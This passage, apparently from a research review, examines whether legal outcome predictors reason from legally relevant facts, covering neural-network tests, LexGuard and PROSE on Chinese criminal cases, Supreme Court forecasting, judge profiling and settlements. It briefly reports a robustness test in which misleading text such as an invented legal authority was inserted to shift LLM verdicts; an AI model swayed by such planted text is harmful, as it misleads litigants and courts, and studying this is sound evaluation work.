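Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77% on test cases in which each ineligible claimant failed only one condition. If half the claimants in these cases were eligible, a network that completely ignored two of the six conditions could still be 83% accurate, so the networks had probably learned some of the other four badly too.

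Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on cases of this harder kind, and the simplest one scored 98% on the harder test. The new age graph showed the correct five-year gap between the sexes, although it still had women qualifying at 45 and men at 50. The simplest network's accuracy on the original test remained 99.25%, so that test could not distinguish a network that ignored age from one that used it roughly as the law required.

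Real claims might resemble the harder cases, because people with no chance of getting a benefit may not apply. Bench-Capon points out that this assumes they know the eligibility conditions.

### A separate test for each condition

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern networks and up to 50,000 training cases, in case the original networks had seen too few. They also turned Bench-Capon's age graph into a general method, modelled on how programmers test each part of a program separately. To test one condition, they generated cases that met all the others, so the right answer depended on that condition alone.

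They also applied the method to real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage caused by a wrongful act. They reduced these rules to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different cases. The person must pay in 112 of them.

One condition is that the act can be attributed to the person, and any one of three grounds is enough. Seven of the eight possible combinations of those grounds therefore satisfy it. A network that always predicted "must pay" would score 87.5% on the cases designed to test this condition, so a score of 88% there would not show that a network had learned it.

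Steging and colleagues found that these tests can show which conditions a network has learned and which it has missed. They could then adjust what it learned by designing new training cases based on the results. But their networks received every fact as a number or a yes-or-no answer, whereas a predictor that reads a description of a case has to find the facts first.

### Editing Chinese criminal cases

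Chen and colleagues tested this harder task in *Which Changes Matter?*, using 8,000 pairs of short Chinese criminal cases built from templates for crimes such as bribery and drug dealing. The predictor has to list the articles of law that apply after a case is edited. The material edits change what someone did, what they intended, how much money or harm was involved, or whether an exception such as self-defence applies. In one pair, the edit adds that a bribe involved an intermediary, that it was in return for a benefit, and that a suspect surrendered to the police. The surrender brings in Article 67 of the Criminal Law, which allows leniency.

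The baseline was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answering directly. Chen and colleagues compared it with LexGuard, their own system, in which GPT-5.2 proposes facts and articles but a solver decides which articles apply. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. LexGuard works as follows:

1. Before it receives any cases, an LLM translates the statutes into logical conditions. Automatic checks look for contradictions and test the conditions on known cases.
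2. One LLM agent reads the case as a prosecutor and another as a defence lawyer. Each lists facts and articles.
3. An LLM converts their facts into fixed fields, such as the actor, the action and the quantity of drugs.
4. The solver rejects any article whose conditions the facts do not meet. If the two sides' facts conflict, the system goes back to the text.
5. An LLM writes up the result as a judgment.

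Each clause of a statute becomes a rule of the form

$$\text{Article}(x)\land\text{Clause}(x)\;\Rightarrow\; L\le y\le U$$

If the facts $x$ satisfy both the general conditions of the article and the specific conditions of the clause, the sentence $y$ must be between $L$ and $U$ months. The conditions do not include ethnicity or other extra-legal factors, so the solver cannot use them, but they could still influence the LLMs that extract the facts.

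### A two-gram drug sale

In one of the paper's examples, a man in Nanchang sold two grams of methamphetamine for 1,000 yuan. Both agents proposed Article 347, on drug trafficking, and Article 67. The prosecutor added Article 65, on repeat offenders, and the defence added Article 64, on confiscation. The solver then tried the penalties for trafficking, starting with the most severe:

| Condition | Penalty | Does it apply? |
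|---|---|---|
| Large quantity or severe circumstances | 15 years, life or death | No |
| 10 to 50 grams | At least 7 years | No |
| Under 10 grams, serious circumstances | 3 to 7 years | No |
| Under 10 grams, no such circumstances | Up to 3 years | Yes |

The system also accepted Article 65, which makes the punishment heavier, and Article 67, which allows a lighter one. Its final judgment was two years in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan. The real court had imposed 14 months and a fine of 11,000 yuan, according to *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the system.

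The logic is sound, but some of the facts do not match the case text printed in *Which Changes Matter?* In that text, police arrested the man and he confessed, but both agents wrote that he had surrendered. They recorded his administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment as previous convictions. The list of structured facts also includes his giving the police a significant clue. Article 67 may apply anyway, because it also covers confessions, and the full court file may mention a conviction. But nothing in the printed text supports treating him as a repeat offender under Article 65, and the solver could not detect this because it received only the agents' version of the facts.

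Changing "he was arrested" to "he turned himself in" would be a material edit, but LexGuard's answer would probably stay the same because it had already recorded the arrest as a surrender. A solver can prove that a conclusion follows from the facts it receives, but this does not help if the LLM fails to pass on the decisive fact.

### How much does the solver help?

LexGuard still did better than GPT-5.2 alone in the tests with edited cases and easily confused articles. These are the main scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

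| Measure | GPT-5.2 | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Change alignment after material edits | 0.743 | 0.835 |
| Exactly the right articles after material edits | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Exactly the right choice among easily confused articles | 0.586 | 0.887 |
| Same answer after misleading text | 0.057 | 0.260 |

The first row is hard to interpret because the formula given earlier counts any change as a success, while the paper's appendix describes change alignment as an average score on edits that should change the answer. The second row is safer to interpret because it counts only answers that exactly match the new list of articles.

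These scores may also be based on far fewer than 8,000 cases. The breakdown of LexGuard's results by type of edit covers 296 cases, of which about 176 should have received a new answer. If the scores in the second row come from those 176, each has a margin of error of six or seven points, nearly as large as the gap between the two systems.

The biggest gain was on groups of similar provisions, such as those on theft and fraud. GPT-5.2 rarely chose the wrong article from a group, but it left out a relevant one 39% of the time. LexGuard reduced this to 10%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the two systems' percentages do not seem to come from the same number of cases. LexGuard's mistakes were concentrated in 11 groups, where it was exactly right in only 14 of 42 cases, and it missed the relevant article in all four smuggling cases.

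After Chen and colleagues inserted misleading text, such as an invented legal authority, LexGuard kept its answer in only 26% of cases and GPT-5.2 in only 6%. Part of this instability may be unrelated to the misleading text, because the tests used real cases with about five applicable articles each, and adding or dropping a single article counts as a different answer. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the list of articles changed when the text stayed the same. Even before they inserted the misleading text, LexGuard's list was exactly right in only 5% to 11% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of attack.

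The solver's advantage was much smaller in the 2025 paper, where Chen and colleagues measured what share of the articles affected by an edit each system named. The earlier version of LexGuard named 56.3% of them, DeepSeek V3 55.9% and GPT-4o 50.7%. This measure also has a weakness, since a system that listed every article in the code would score 100%.

### Guilty on an accusation alone

A court must decide whether the facts establish the charge before it asks which articles apply. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, study what they call guilty bias, the tendency to predict guilt even after a decisive fact has changed. They built 11,478 pairs of Chinese cases covering 261 charges. In each pair, one version establishes the charge, and the other changes one condition so that it no longer does.

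The stolen drill can illustrate the three forms this change can take. Reed might have meant to return the drill, which would mean an element of the offence is missing. He might have needed it to free someone from a burning car, which could justify taking it. Or he might have been unable to control his actions because of a mental disorder, which would remove his culpability.

An LLM wrote the edited versions, with instructions not to include phrases such as "not guilty". Two criminal law students then independently reviewed each of 12,564 candidate pairs. They agreed on 88%, and a law professor decided the rest. These checks were much more careful than those behind most of the immaterial edits in earlier studies.

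Wang and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, in versions not trained as chatbots. Given a charge and the facts, Qwen answered that the charge was established for both cases in about 54% of the test pairs, and GLM did so in about 45%.

A second test removed evidence instead of changing it. Wang and colleagues took 1,150 cases in which the facts established the charge and rewrote them with only part of the facts, or with nothing except a sentence saying that the defendant was accused of the crime. The table shows how often Qwen answered that the charge was established, in percent:

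| Version of Qwen | Accusation only | Some facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8 | 94.8 | 97.7 |
| Fine-tuned on the pairs | 100.0 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Edited with PROSE | 10.3 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

Removing every piece of evidence lowered the original model's rate of guilty answers by only four points. Wang and colleagues had asked whether the facts established the charge, and a bare accusation contains no such facts. Criminal courts follow the principle *in dubio pro reo*, that doubt should benefit the accused. The small drop could be reasonable if the task were to forecast outcomes, because an accusation usually leads to a conviction in a court that convicts nearly everyone.

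The second row is a modern version of Bench-Capon's result. The fine-tuned Qwen, which had been trained further on both versions of 9,181 pairs, scored a macro-F1 of 98.9 on new pairs. But it classified the charge as established every time it was given only an accusation, so the high score is not good evidence that it had learned what makes a defendant guilty.

Wang and colleagues suspect shortcut learning, which could have come from the way they made the pairs. Nearly half of the pairs change the defendant's culpability, and every edited case about mental incapacity had to mention a psychiatric evaluation. A model could learn to answer "guilty" unless it sees an addition of this kind, and it would then answer "guilty" when given only an accusation.

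### Correcting one verdict without losing the other

Making a model less inclined to find guilt is easy, but it may then reject charges that the evidence supports. In one comparison, a method that adds a simulated defence lawyer reduced GLM's false guilty answers to 8% of cases where the charge was not established, but also made the model reject 56% of established charges.

PROSE, the method after which the paper is named, tries to correct the wrong verdict in a pair while preserving the right one. It edits the model's weights once, in three steps:

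1. For pairs that the model already judges correctly, it compares the numbers inside the network just before the answer. The difference between the two versions gives a direction that leads towards "not established".
2. For each wrong guilty verdict, it looks for a small shift, based partly on that direction, that reverses the verdict. It weakens any part of the shift that would also affect correct guilty verdicts.
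3. It calculates a change to the weights, $\Delta W$, that reproduces those shifts and has as little effect as possible on other cases.

The third step minimizes

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W K-T\rVert^2}{n}+\sum_a\frac{\omega_a}{n_a}\lVert \Delta W K_a\rVert^2+\mu\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2$$

$K$ holds the network's internal values at the $n$ places where it needs a correction, and $T$ holds the shifts needed there. The first term is small when the edit repairs the wrong verdicts. Each $K_a$ holds the values for a group of cases that the model already gets right. The second term penalizes any effect the edit has on those cases, and $\omega_a$ sets how much each group counts. The last term keeps the edit small.

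The next table shows what happened to the test pairs in which the original model had found the charge established both times, in percent:

| Result after the edit | Qwen | GLM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guilty verdict corrected | 85.3 | 67.4 |
| Right guilty verdict preserved | 90.8 | 94.0 |
| Both | 76.3 | 62.2 |

The second term of the formula is mainly responsible for preserving correct guilty verdicts. Without it, Qwen kept only 41% of them and GLM only 3%. Wang and colleagues also compared PROSE with raising the threshold for a guilty answer until it corrected as many wrong verdicts as PROSE did. Over the whole test set, the higher threshold reversed 17.5% of Qwen's correct guilty verdicts, compared with 8.5% for PROSE. For GLM, the figures were 24.3% and 7.1%.

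Qwen and GLM did worst when the edit changed an element of the offence, such as Reed's intention to return the drill. Qwen got both versions right in 57% of these pairs, compared with 83% when the change concerned culpability. For GLM, the figures were 42% and 84%. The gap might arise because a psychiatric evaluation adds conspicuous new text, while a change of intention may alter only a few words.

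PROSE also helped less on cases from other collections. On 800 texts made from 200 such cases, it reduced how often Qwen answered guilty when the evidence was insufficient from 63% to 49.5%. But Qwen also wrongly rejected 14% of supported charges, up from 3%, so overall accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. On a smaller collection, accuracy rose by about 15 points.

These figures show that a high score on edited cases can depend on how the cases were edited. Qwen and GLM are much smaller than GPT-5.2, so leading models might not convict on an accusation alone.

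### Applying and distinguishing precedents

Lawyers in common law systems compare whole cases in a similar way. A judge applies a precedent when the new case should have the same result, and distinguishes it when a decisive fact differs. If an earlier court convicted someone who took a neighbour's lawnmower and sold it, Reed's lawyer would distinguish that case by pointing out that Reed meant to return the drill.

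Valvoda and Cotterell looked for both uses of precedent in classifiers trained on human rights judgments. They counted an earlier case as applied if its outcome matched the new case's, and as distinguished if the outcomes were opposite. This method is rough because a judge can also cite a case for a minor point unrelated to who won.

The correlation of 0.18 mentioned earlier was for applied precedents. For distinguished precedents, the highest was 0.02. Even the 0.18 is little evidence of legal reasoning, because it covers all earlier cases in which the same articles were at issue and the court found a violation, whether or not the judge cited those cases. A classifier naturally learns to predict a violation from past cases labelled as violations.

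For the precedents that judges actually cited, no correlation was above 0.013. That looks damning, but rank correlations cannot be high when one of the two categories is very rare. If a share $p$ of the training cases counts as cited, the maximum is

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

If judges cite one training case in a thousand, a classifier would reach only about 0.05 even if its most influential cases were exactly the cited ones. The results for cited cases are therefore compatible with a weak but real connection. The results for distinguished precedents are also uncertain, because the data include only 193 citations of them, compared with 2,308 of applied precedents.

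The classifier with the lowest F1 score, 0.64, had an overall correlation of 0.137 with the judges' precedents, compared with 0.085 for the classifier with the highest F1 score, 0.68. Four classifiers are too few to show that more accurate classifiers generally agree less with judges. But Bench-Capon saw something similar in 1993, when the only one of his original networks that responded to a claimant's age was the least accurate.

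## Should a prediction rest only on legally relevant facts?

A predictor can be accurate without reasoning like a court, so anyone who builds or buys one has to decide how much its reasoning matters for their purpose. A forecaster wants to know everything that affects a decision, including things that shouldn't, while a judge needs reasons that the law accepts. A lawyer advising a client needs both, which makes the choice hardest.

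### Law as prophecy

The classic argument for using any information that helps predict a decision comes from *The Path of the Law* (1897). Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts and later a US Supreme Court justice, wrote that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He suggested looking at the law as a bad man would, who cares nothing for right and wrong but wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. The bad man is interested in legal theories only if they affect what the courts will do to him.

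On this view, relevance is also a matter of prediction. In Holmes's example, a lawyer doesn't mention that his client wore a white hat when he made a contract, because the lawyer foresees that the courts will act the same way whatever the client had on his head. If judges did treat people in white hats more harshly, the bad man would want to know so that he could avoid wearing one.

According to Posner and Saran, the legal realists of the early twentieth century believed that policy views and psychological quirks influence judges' decisions, along with the application of established rules to new facts. Holmes had already written that the logical form of a judgment conceals a choice between competing policies, "often an inarticulate and unconscious judgment". If the realists are right, a predictor that uses only the facts judges cite will miss part of what determines the result. For example,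 none of the judges in the simulated war crimes appeal mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have affected their votes.

Holmes gives less support to statistical predictors than his most quoted lines suggest. His remark that the future belonged to "the man of statistics and the master of economics" comes from a passage about whether old rules still serve a purpose. He wanted lawyers to examine those rules, and judges to weigh social advantages openly. His definition of law as a prediction of what courts will do is also of little use to a judge. A judge on a country's highest court cannot find out what the law requires by predicting the court's decision, because that decision depends on the judge's own.

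### Forecasting the Supreme Court without reading the arguments

In *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) made predictions for about 28,000 US Supreme Court decisions from 1816 to 2015, and for more than 240,000 votes by individual justices, without assessing the merits of the cases.

Katz and colleagues took their inputs from a database in which experts had coded features of each case, including the parties, the court it came from, the legal issue, the month of the hearing and the reason the Supreme Court agreed to take it. They added how often each justice had voted to reverse, how often the justice had dissented and how far left or right the justice had voted. They also measured the ideological distance between each justice's voting record and the decision under review.

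A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learned from earlier terms and predicted each justice's vote. The case prediction depended on whether most of the justices would vote to reverse. The comparison is with a simple rule that always predicts whichever result was more common in the previous ten terms:

| Correct predictions | Random forest | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
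| Decisions | 70.2% | 67.5% |
| Individual votes | 71.9% | 66.2% |

The random forest predicted decisions correctly about 2.7 percentage points more often than the simple rule with a ten-term window, a difference of roughly 760 cases over two centuries. Katz and colleagues chose that window with hindsight because it worked well, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the random forest. Still, someone who knew only how the Court had recently tended to decide could do nearly as well. The random forest correctly predicted only half of the reversals, and its performance against the simple rules declined after John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005.

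One input is the time between the hearing and the decision, because the fastest decisions are nearly always unanimous. A forecaster can update the elapsed time as the weeks pass, but nobody knows the full delay until the decision arrives. The 70.2% figure therefore seems to describe forecasts made at the last moment, too late for most people deciding whether to settle.

Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, call the inputs to this predictor "extra-legal" because they are unrelated to the merits of the case. That description is a little too strong, since the inputs include the legal issue, but none of them shows which side has the better argument. An investor whose shares will rise or fall with the decision has no reason to care about that, because the investor needs a good probability, and leaving out a justice's voting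 record would make it worse.

A forecaster might still prefer legally relevant facts because they can stay useful for longer. The elements of theft can stay the same for decades, but a justice's voting record is no longer useful once that justice retires.

### Reasons that the parties can answer

Suppose Daniel Reed is charged with theft, and most people from his street who face that charge are convicted. This may help a forecaster predict the verdict, but a judge cannot convict Reed because of it.

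One argument against letting legally irrelevant facts affect a prediction is that courts should treat like cases alike. In common law systems, precedent serves this purpose. Valvoda and Cotterell write that two cases with the same facts must have the same outcome, but that no two cases are exactly the same in practice. A court therefore has to know which differences to ignore before it can call two cases alike. If a defendant's address counts, two people who took a drill with the same intention can receive different verdicts.

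Reed also has to be able to answer the case against him. Suttle and Lillis quote a description of a fair hearing in which the decision is based only on material the parties could respond to, and the reasons address their arguments. Reed can call a witness who heard him say he would return the drill, but no witness can help him against the statistic about his street, because it may be true and isn't about anything he did.

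Finally, a judgment guides people other than the parties. If the court acquits Reed because he meant to return the drill, his neighbours learn that taking something with the intention of returning it may not be theft. They could not learn this from an acquittal based on a pattern across hundreds of features of past cases.

These arguments concern what a judge may base a decision on, so they do not settle whether the judge may look at a prediction before deciding. Judges have always taken an interest in how their colleagues decide cases, and rightly so, because a decision that most competent judges would reach is more likely to be right.

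### What can a bare prediction tell a judge?

Bex and Prakken ask what a judge learns from a predictor that gives an outcome without legal reasons. Suppose the predictor was right in 80% of the test cases in which it predicted dismissal, and it now predicts dismissal in the judge's case. The judge might conclude that there is an 80% probability that a colleague would dismiss the case.

That conclusion assumes that judges still decide on the same grounds, that the mix of cases is the same, and that the predictor was right in the test for the right reasons. Even if all this holds, the 80% describes a group of cases, and the judge knows much more about this case than its membership in that group.

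Bex and Prakken compare this to drawing a ball from an urn in which 80% of the balls are red. Someone who knows nothing else should expect red. But suppose the person who filled the urn put all the red balls in first, then the blue ones, and never shook it. Anyone who knows this and takes a ball from the top should expect blue, even though 80% of the balls in the urn are still red.

Easy and hard cases create the same problem in court. If a predictor is always right in the 60% of cases that are clear and right half the time in the other 40%, its overall accuracy is

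$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0.5=0.8$$

This predictor is no better than chance in hard cases, where judges most want help. A judge has to study a case to find out whether it is hard, and Bex and Prakken argue that by then the judge can ignore the prediction. They conclude that a predictor can help in an individual case only if it gives legal justifications, and that only the justifications should matter to the judge.

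This argument is convincing when the judge knows only a predictor's overall accuracy, but less so when the predictor gives a separate probability for each case. Bex and Prakken reply that a predictor can be very confident and wrong, but researchers can check how often that happens. The model that Lera and colleagues trained on US civil cases was nearly always right when it was most confident of a win or a loss, so software can apparently identify some clear cases without a judge's help.

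A judge could use such a prediction as a warning. If the predictor is confident of dismissal and the judge is about to rule the other way, the judge could reread the file for something they missed, without treating the prediction itself as a reason to dismiss. Even this use carries a risk, because a judge who double-checks only unusual decisions will probably make fewer of them, whether or not the usual decision is right.

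Knowing more about a case does not always lead to a better judgment. Posner and Saran discuss Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical model with the same information predicted this risk better than the judges did. Using it could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

But that model predicted what defendants would do, while a legal outcome predictor predicts what judges will do. The risk of flight matters under New York law, so a good estimate of it is legally relevant. Researchers can check that estimate against what released defendants later did, but no later event will reveal whether Reed was dishonest when he took the drill.

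A predictor trained on thousands of judgments could still make fewer random mistakes than an individual judge, because many of the judges' mistakes would be in different directions and average out. But it would also learn any bias the judges share.

### Two judges and one motion

Suppose judge A grants 60% of a certain kind of motion (a request for a court order) and judge B grants 30%. Both judges decide the same number of these motions, and a clerk assigns them at random, so the difference comes from the judges.

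A client is considering a motion that would cost \$10,000 and be worth \$25,000 if it succeeds. A predictor that ignores the judge gives it a 45% chance, so the client expects to gain \$1,250 on average:

$$0.45\times 25{,}000-10{,}000=1{,}250$$

Before judge B, the motion's real chance of success is 30% and the client's expected loss is \$2,500. Before judge A, the expected gain is \$5,000. The judge's identity should not affect the result, but a lawyer who ignores it gives bad advice to a client before judge B and understates the motion's value to a client before judge A.

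Anyone who wants a high accuracy score also has a reason to use the judge's name. Without it, the best strategy is to predict that every motion will fail, which is right 55% of the time. Predicting success before judge A and failure before judge B is right 65% of the time, and it requires no knowledge of the law and no reading of the motions.

If the court gave the same software to the two judges as a decision aid, it would show judge A 60% and judge B 30% for identical motions. Each judge would see their usual practice presented as normal, so the software would help preserve a difference that the court should want to remove.

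Deleting the names would make the software show 45% to both, which is consistent but not necessarily right. If judge B is reading the law correctly and judge A is too generous, moving both towards 45% would make judge B's decisions worse. The grant rates can't show which judge is right, so someone has to read the law to find out.

Without random assignment, the gap might not exist at all. In this second version of the example, both judges grant 75% of strong motions and 15% of weak ones:

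| Judge | Strong motions per 100 | Weak motions per 100 | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 25 | 60% |
| B | 25 | 75 | 30% |

The judges behave identically, and only their caseloads differ. A client with a strong motion before judge B has a 75% chance of success, so a lawyer who quotes judge B's overall rate of 30% would badly mislead the client. As in Bex and Prakken's urn example, the lawyer knows something about the motion that the overall rate doesn't reflect. A judge's record belongs in legal advice only if it comes from comparable motions.

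### Does prediction undermine the law?

Some critics object to predicting rulings without legal reasons even when no judge uses the predictions. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, argue that this treats judges like storms, whose paths a forecaster can predict from past storms without understanding the atmosphere. A legal system depends on people trying to persuade each other with reasons, and a method that ignores the meaning of words leaves this out.

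Their main example is the Strasbourg classifier that Aletras and colleagues built in 2016. The group of words that best predicted a violation of the right to private and family life included "son" and "russian". If the court used the classifier to choose which applications to hear first, as Aletras and colleagues suggested, it might put sons ahead of daughters and Russians ahead of Poles.

Pasquale and Cashwell mention that "burial", "attack" and "died" were also predictive, so the words probably come from a set of similar cases about violent deaths. That would explain the correlation but would not help a mother whose application is about her daughter.

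They also suggest, less convincingly, that with enough data on irrelevant things, such as the size of judges' shirt buttons, researchers might reach 79% accuracy too. A search through thousands of irrelevant features will certainly find some that match past decisions by chance, but such coincidences rarely carry over to new cases, and Aletras and colleagues tested their classifier on cases left out of its training. This kind of test doesn't protect against systematic clues, like the word "represented" in a later collection of Strasbourg cases, because those do carry over.

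Defenders of prediction say it gives more people access to justice. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer might learn from a cheap forecast that a claim is worth bringing. Pasquale and Cashwell answer that richer litigants will have better software, as they already have better lawyers. Both could be true, since a forecast might help the tenant but help the landlord's company even more.

Prediction can also expose unequal treatment. A client who appears before judge B sees only one decision, so they could not discover the gap between 60% and 30% alone. Pasquale and Cashwell accept that an analyst may reveal irrelevant details that seem to drive judgments, but point out that the analyst may then sell the predictor to lawyers, who use it to turn away clients whom judges treat unfairly. Fewer cases may then challenge the gap, although publishing it may lead to reform.

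### How forecasts change settlements

Most disputes never reach a judgment, so forecasts can affect people mainly through settlements. Suppose a claimant would receive $J$ after winning and has a chance $p$ of doing so. Going to court costs the claimant $c_1$ and the defendant $c_2$, and each side pays its own costs. If both sides care only about the average result, they can agree on any settlement $s$ in the range

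$$pJ-c_1\le s\le pJ+c_2$$

The claimant would rather go to court than accept less than the lower limit, and the defendant would rather go to court than pay more than the upper limit. With $J$ = \$100,000 and costs of \$10,000 on each side, the range depends on the forecasts as follows:

| Claimant's forecast | Defendant's forecast | Least the claimant accepts | Most the defendant pays |
|---|---|---|---|
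| 60% | 60% | \$50,000 | \$70,000 |
| 30% | 30% | \$20,000 | \$40,000 |
| 30% | 60% | \$20,000 | \$70,000 |

In the first row, a shared forecast helps both sides. They can settle for \$60,000 and save \$20,000 in costs.

Suppose the second row describes claimants from a minority whose testimony judges have wrongly tended to disbelieve. The 30% forecast may be accurate, but it cuts the likely settlement from about \$60,000 to about \$30,000, so the judges' bias lowers payments even in cases that no judge has heard. If a claim is worth only \$20,000, a 30% chance of winning is worth \$6,000, which is less than the cost of going to court, so the claimant may give up.

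The third row shows why access to a predictor matters. A defendant with a good predictor knows that the claim has a 60% chance of succeeding, while the claimant roughly guesses 30%. The defendant can offer \$30,000, and the claimant will accept. Pasquale and Cashwell propose that anyone who uses a predictor during litigation should have to tell the judge and the other side. They also want all parties to have equal access to technology that strongly influences advocacy. Disclosure alone might not help this claimant much, because the claimant could learn that the defendant has a forecast without learning what it is.

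Settlements also change the data available to later predictors. Cases that settle or never start leave no judgment, so a biased court has fewer chances to correct itself and its old judgments remain the main evidence. This doesn't necessarily make the data more biased. If only the minority's strongest claims continue to judgment, the group's success rate will rise, and a later predictor might be too optimistic about the group's ordinary claims.

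### Who decides what is relevant?

All these arguments depend on people being able to tell which facts are legally relevant. They can do so for Reed's white skin and Holmes's white hat, but many other facts are harder to classify.

Whether remorse is relevant depends on what the court is deciding. If Reed apologizes a week after keeping the drill, he is still guilty of theft, but in many legal systems a judge may give him a lighter sentence. The war crimes appeal concerned only whether the conviction should stand, so the experimenters could treat the defendant's regret as irrelevant. A predictor should therefore ignore remorse in that appeal but consider it in many sentencing hearings.

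Some laws let the judge decide, in part, which facts are relevant. In the car accident case, South Dakota law called for applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. According to *Silicon Formalism*, the materials even let a court consider which state has the better law. One judge chose Kansas, where the accident happened, over Nebraska, where both people lived. The judge noted that the injured woman had been treated in Kansas, and that the driver's time in Nebraska might have been "accidental" because he had been in prison there.

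The prison term was presumably one of the details that made the driver unsympathetic, but the judge treated it as evidence about whether Nebraska was really his home. This may have been a sound legal point or a respectable way to express dislike, and the written opinion does not show which. The experimenters had labelled sympathy irrelevant in advance, but under an open standard a detail that affects sympathy can also support a legal argument.

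Legally relevant facts can also be proxies for protected traits. Courts almost everywhere may properly consider previous convictions in sentencing. Suppose that two ethnic groups commit offences equally often, but the police catch members of one group twice as often. Its members will have about twice as many convictions, and a predictor that has no data on ethnicity will still predict longer sentences for them. Removing previous convictions would reduce that difference, but the predictor would then lack a fact that the law requires judges to consider.

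Limiting predictors to legally relevant facts would therefore exclude Reed's ethnicity and street, but it would not guarantee equal treatment. The predictions would still reflect any unfairness in the law itself or in how the police and courts record the facts.

### Is a strict rule-follower a good judge?

Someone who wants a machine to decide cases has to choose whether it should follow the law as written or the law as judges apply it. Posner and Saran use the term formalism for following legal rules without regard to anything else. Sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, and they ask whether this made it a better or worse judge than the humans.

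The case for formalism is that a judge who departs from a rule replaces the legislature's choice with their own, which the parties could not have foreseen when they acted. New York's bail law was meant to stop judges from considering how serious the alleged crime was, but many did so anyway. A formalist would call this disobedience, but Posner and Saran suggest that it might also be a normal part of a legal system, in which judges adapt statutes to real disputes and avoid results that the public would find absurd.

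They lean towards the view that GPT-4o was the worse judge, because it decided like the law students. They argue that anyone who prefers it must believe that students make better judges than professionals do. That doesn't follow, because students might be better at ignoring sympathy in one written appeal and still be worse at most of a judge's work. The students also reasoned differently from GPT-4o. In their explanations, 63% of the students discussed policy, compared with 16% of the judges and none of GPT-4o's decisions. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that pointed to the opposite result from the one they chose, which GPT-4o never did.

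GPT-4o's formalism was also hard to change. Posner and Saran gave it a well-known essay by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about explorers who killed and ate a companion to survive. GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would uphold the war crimes conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But when the researchers told it to adopt each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. As a realist, it merely gave policy reasons for the result it had already reached as a formalist.

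The best argument for leaving judges some freedom comes from the car accident case. The human judges seemed reluctant to apply the Kansas limit on damages, while GPT-5 applied it whenever the rules called for Kansas law. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019, as *Silicon Formalism* notes, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the limit because it violated the right to a jury trial. This shows that a rule can be open to challenge while it is still in force, and a court that only applies existing rules will not change them. The later ruling doesn't make the earlier decisions correct, since the judges had to apply the law as it stood and few, if any, can have been thinking of the right to a jury trial.

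The case for strict rule-following therefore seems strongest where a clear and widely accepted rule settles the matter. Posner and Saran imagine AI deciding minor disputes of this kind, with human judges reviewing the results. Under an open standard, the decision-maker must weigh competing considerations, so a machine that always reaches the same answer may not be more faithful to the law.

### France's ban on profiling judges

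French courts publish their decisions, usually with the judges' names. In March 2019, France responded to the problem of the two judges by making it a crime to reuse judges' and court clerks' identity data to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that profiling could expose judges to pressure or encourage litigants to choose their court strategically.

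Under the ban, a French company may still predict a case's outcome from the facts, the type of claim or the court. But it may not use judges' names to calculate, for example, that judge A grants 60% of motions and judge B 30%. This restriction does little harm to a decision aid, because a judge's name is not a good reason for a decision.

A ban on profiling judges does more harm to advice and research. The client before judge B still faces a 30% chance, but software can give only the average of 45%. An experienced local lawyer probably knows about judge B from years in the same courtroom, so the ban mostly disadvantages clients who cannot hire one. It also applies to people who want to compare judges to expose unequal treatment, which makes it harder to discover whether judges treat like cases alike.

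## Which tools are in use, and what testing do existing rules require?

France's ban limits the information a predictor may use but does not require anyone to check that the predictor works. Few rules elsewhere require testing of the forecasts that companies sell to lawyers. From December 2027, EU rules will require testing of some tools that judges use.

### Forecasts for sale

Lex Machina, owned by the legal publisher LexisNexis, collects US court records and mostly provides statistics on how often a judge grants a certain kind of motion, how long cases take and how much winners receive. The lawyer makes the forecast from those figures and has to judge whether the earlier motions were comparable.

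Pre/Dicta, another US product, itself predicts how a named federal judge will rule on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case at an early stage. It uses data about the judge, the parties and their lawyers, but not the legal arguments. Selling it for French cases would presumably be a crime. The company has advertised accuracy of about 85%. That would be much better than always predicting that the motion will be granted if judges granted half of these motions, but no better if they granted 85% of them.

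Pre/Dicta's prediction does not depend on the text of the lawyers' documents, so it cannot change when someone corrects a typo or adds a decisive argument. The tool would therefore pass any test that requires the prediction to stay the same when the arguments are reworded, but fail any test that requires it to change when their substance changes.

Blue J, a Canadian company, built a tool to predict how courts would decide tax disputes, such as whether a worker is an employee or a contractor. The user answered fixed questions about the facts, and a classifier trained on past judgments predicted the decision. The company claimed more than 90% accuracy. Because the classifier used only the answers to these questions, rewording the description of a case could not change its prediction. But the user had to make some of the legal judgments, such as how much control an employer had, and two people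 may disagree about that. Blue J has since moved its main business to an LLM that answers tax questions in ordinary language, so the wording of a question can affect the answer.

These accuracy figures come from the vendors. Even if they are right, a buyer can't tell from them how often an immaterial edit would change a prediction.

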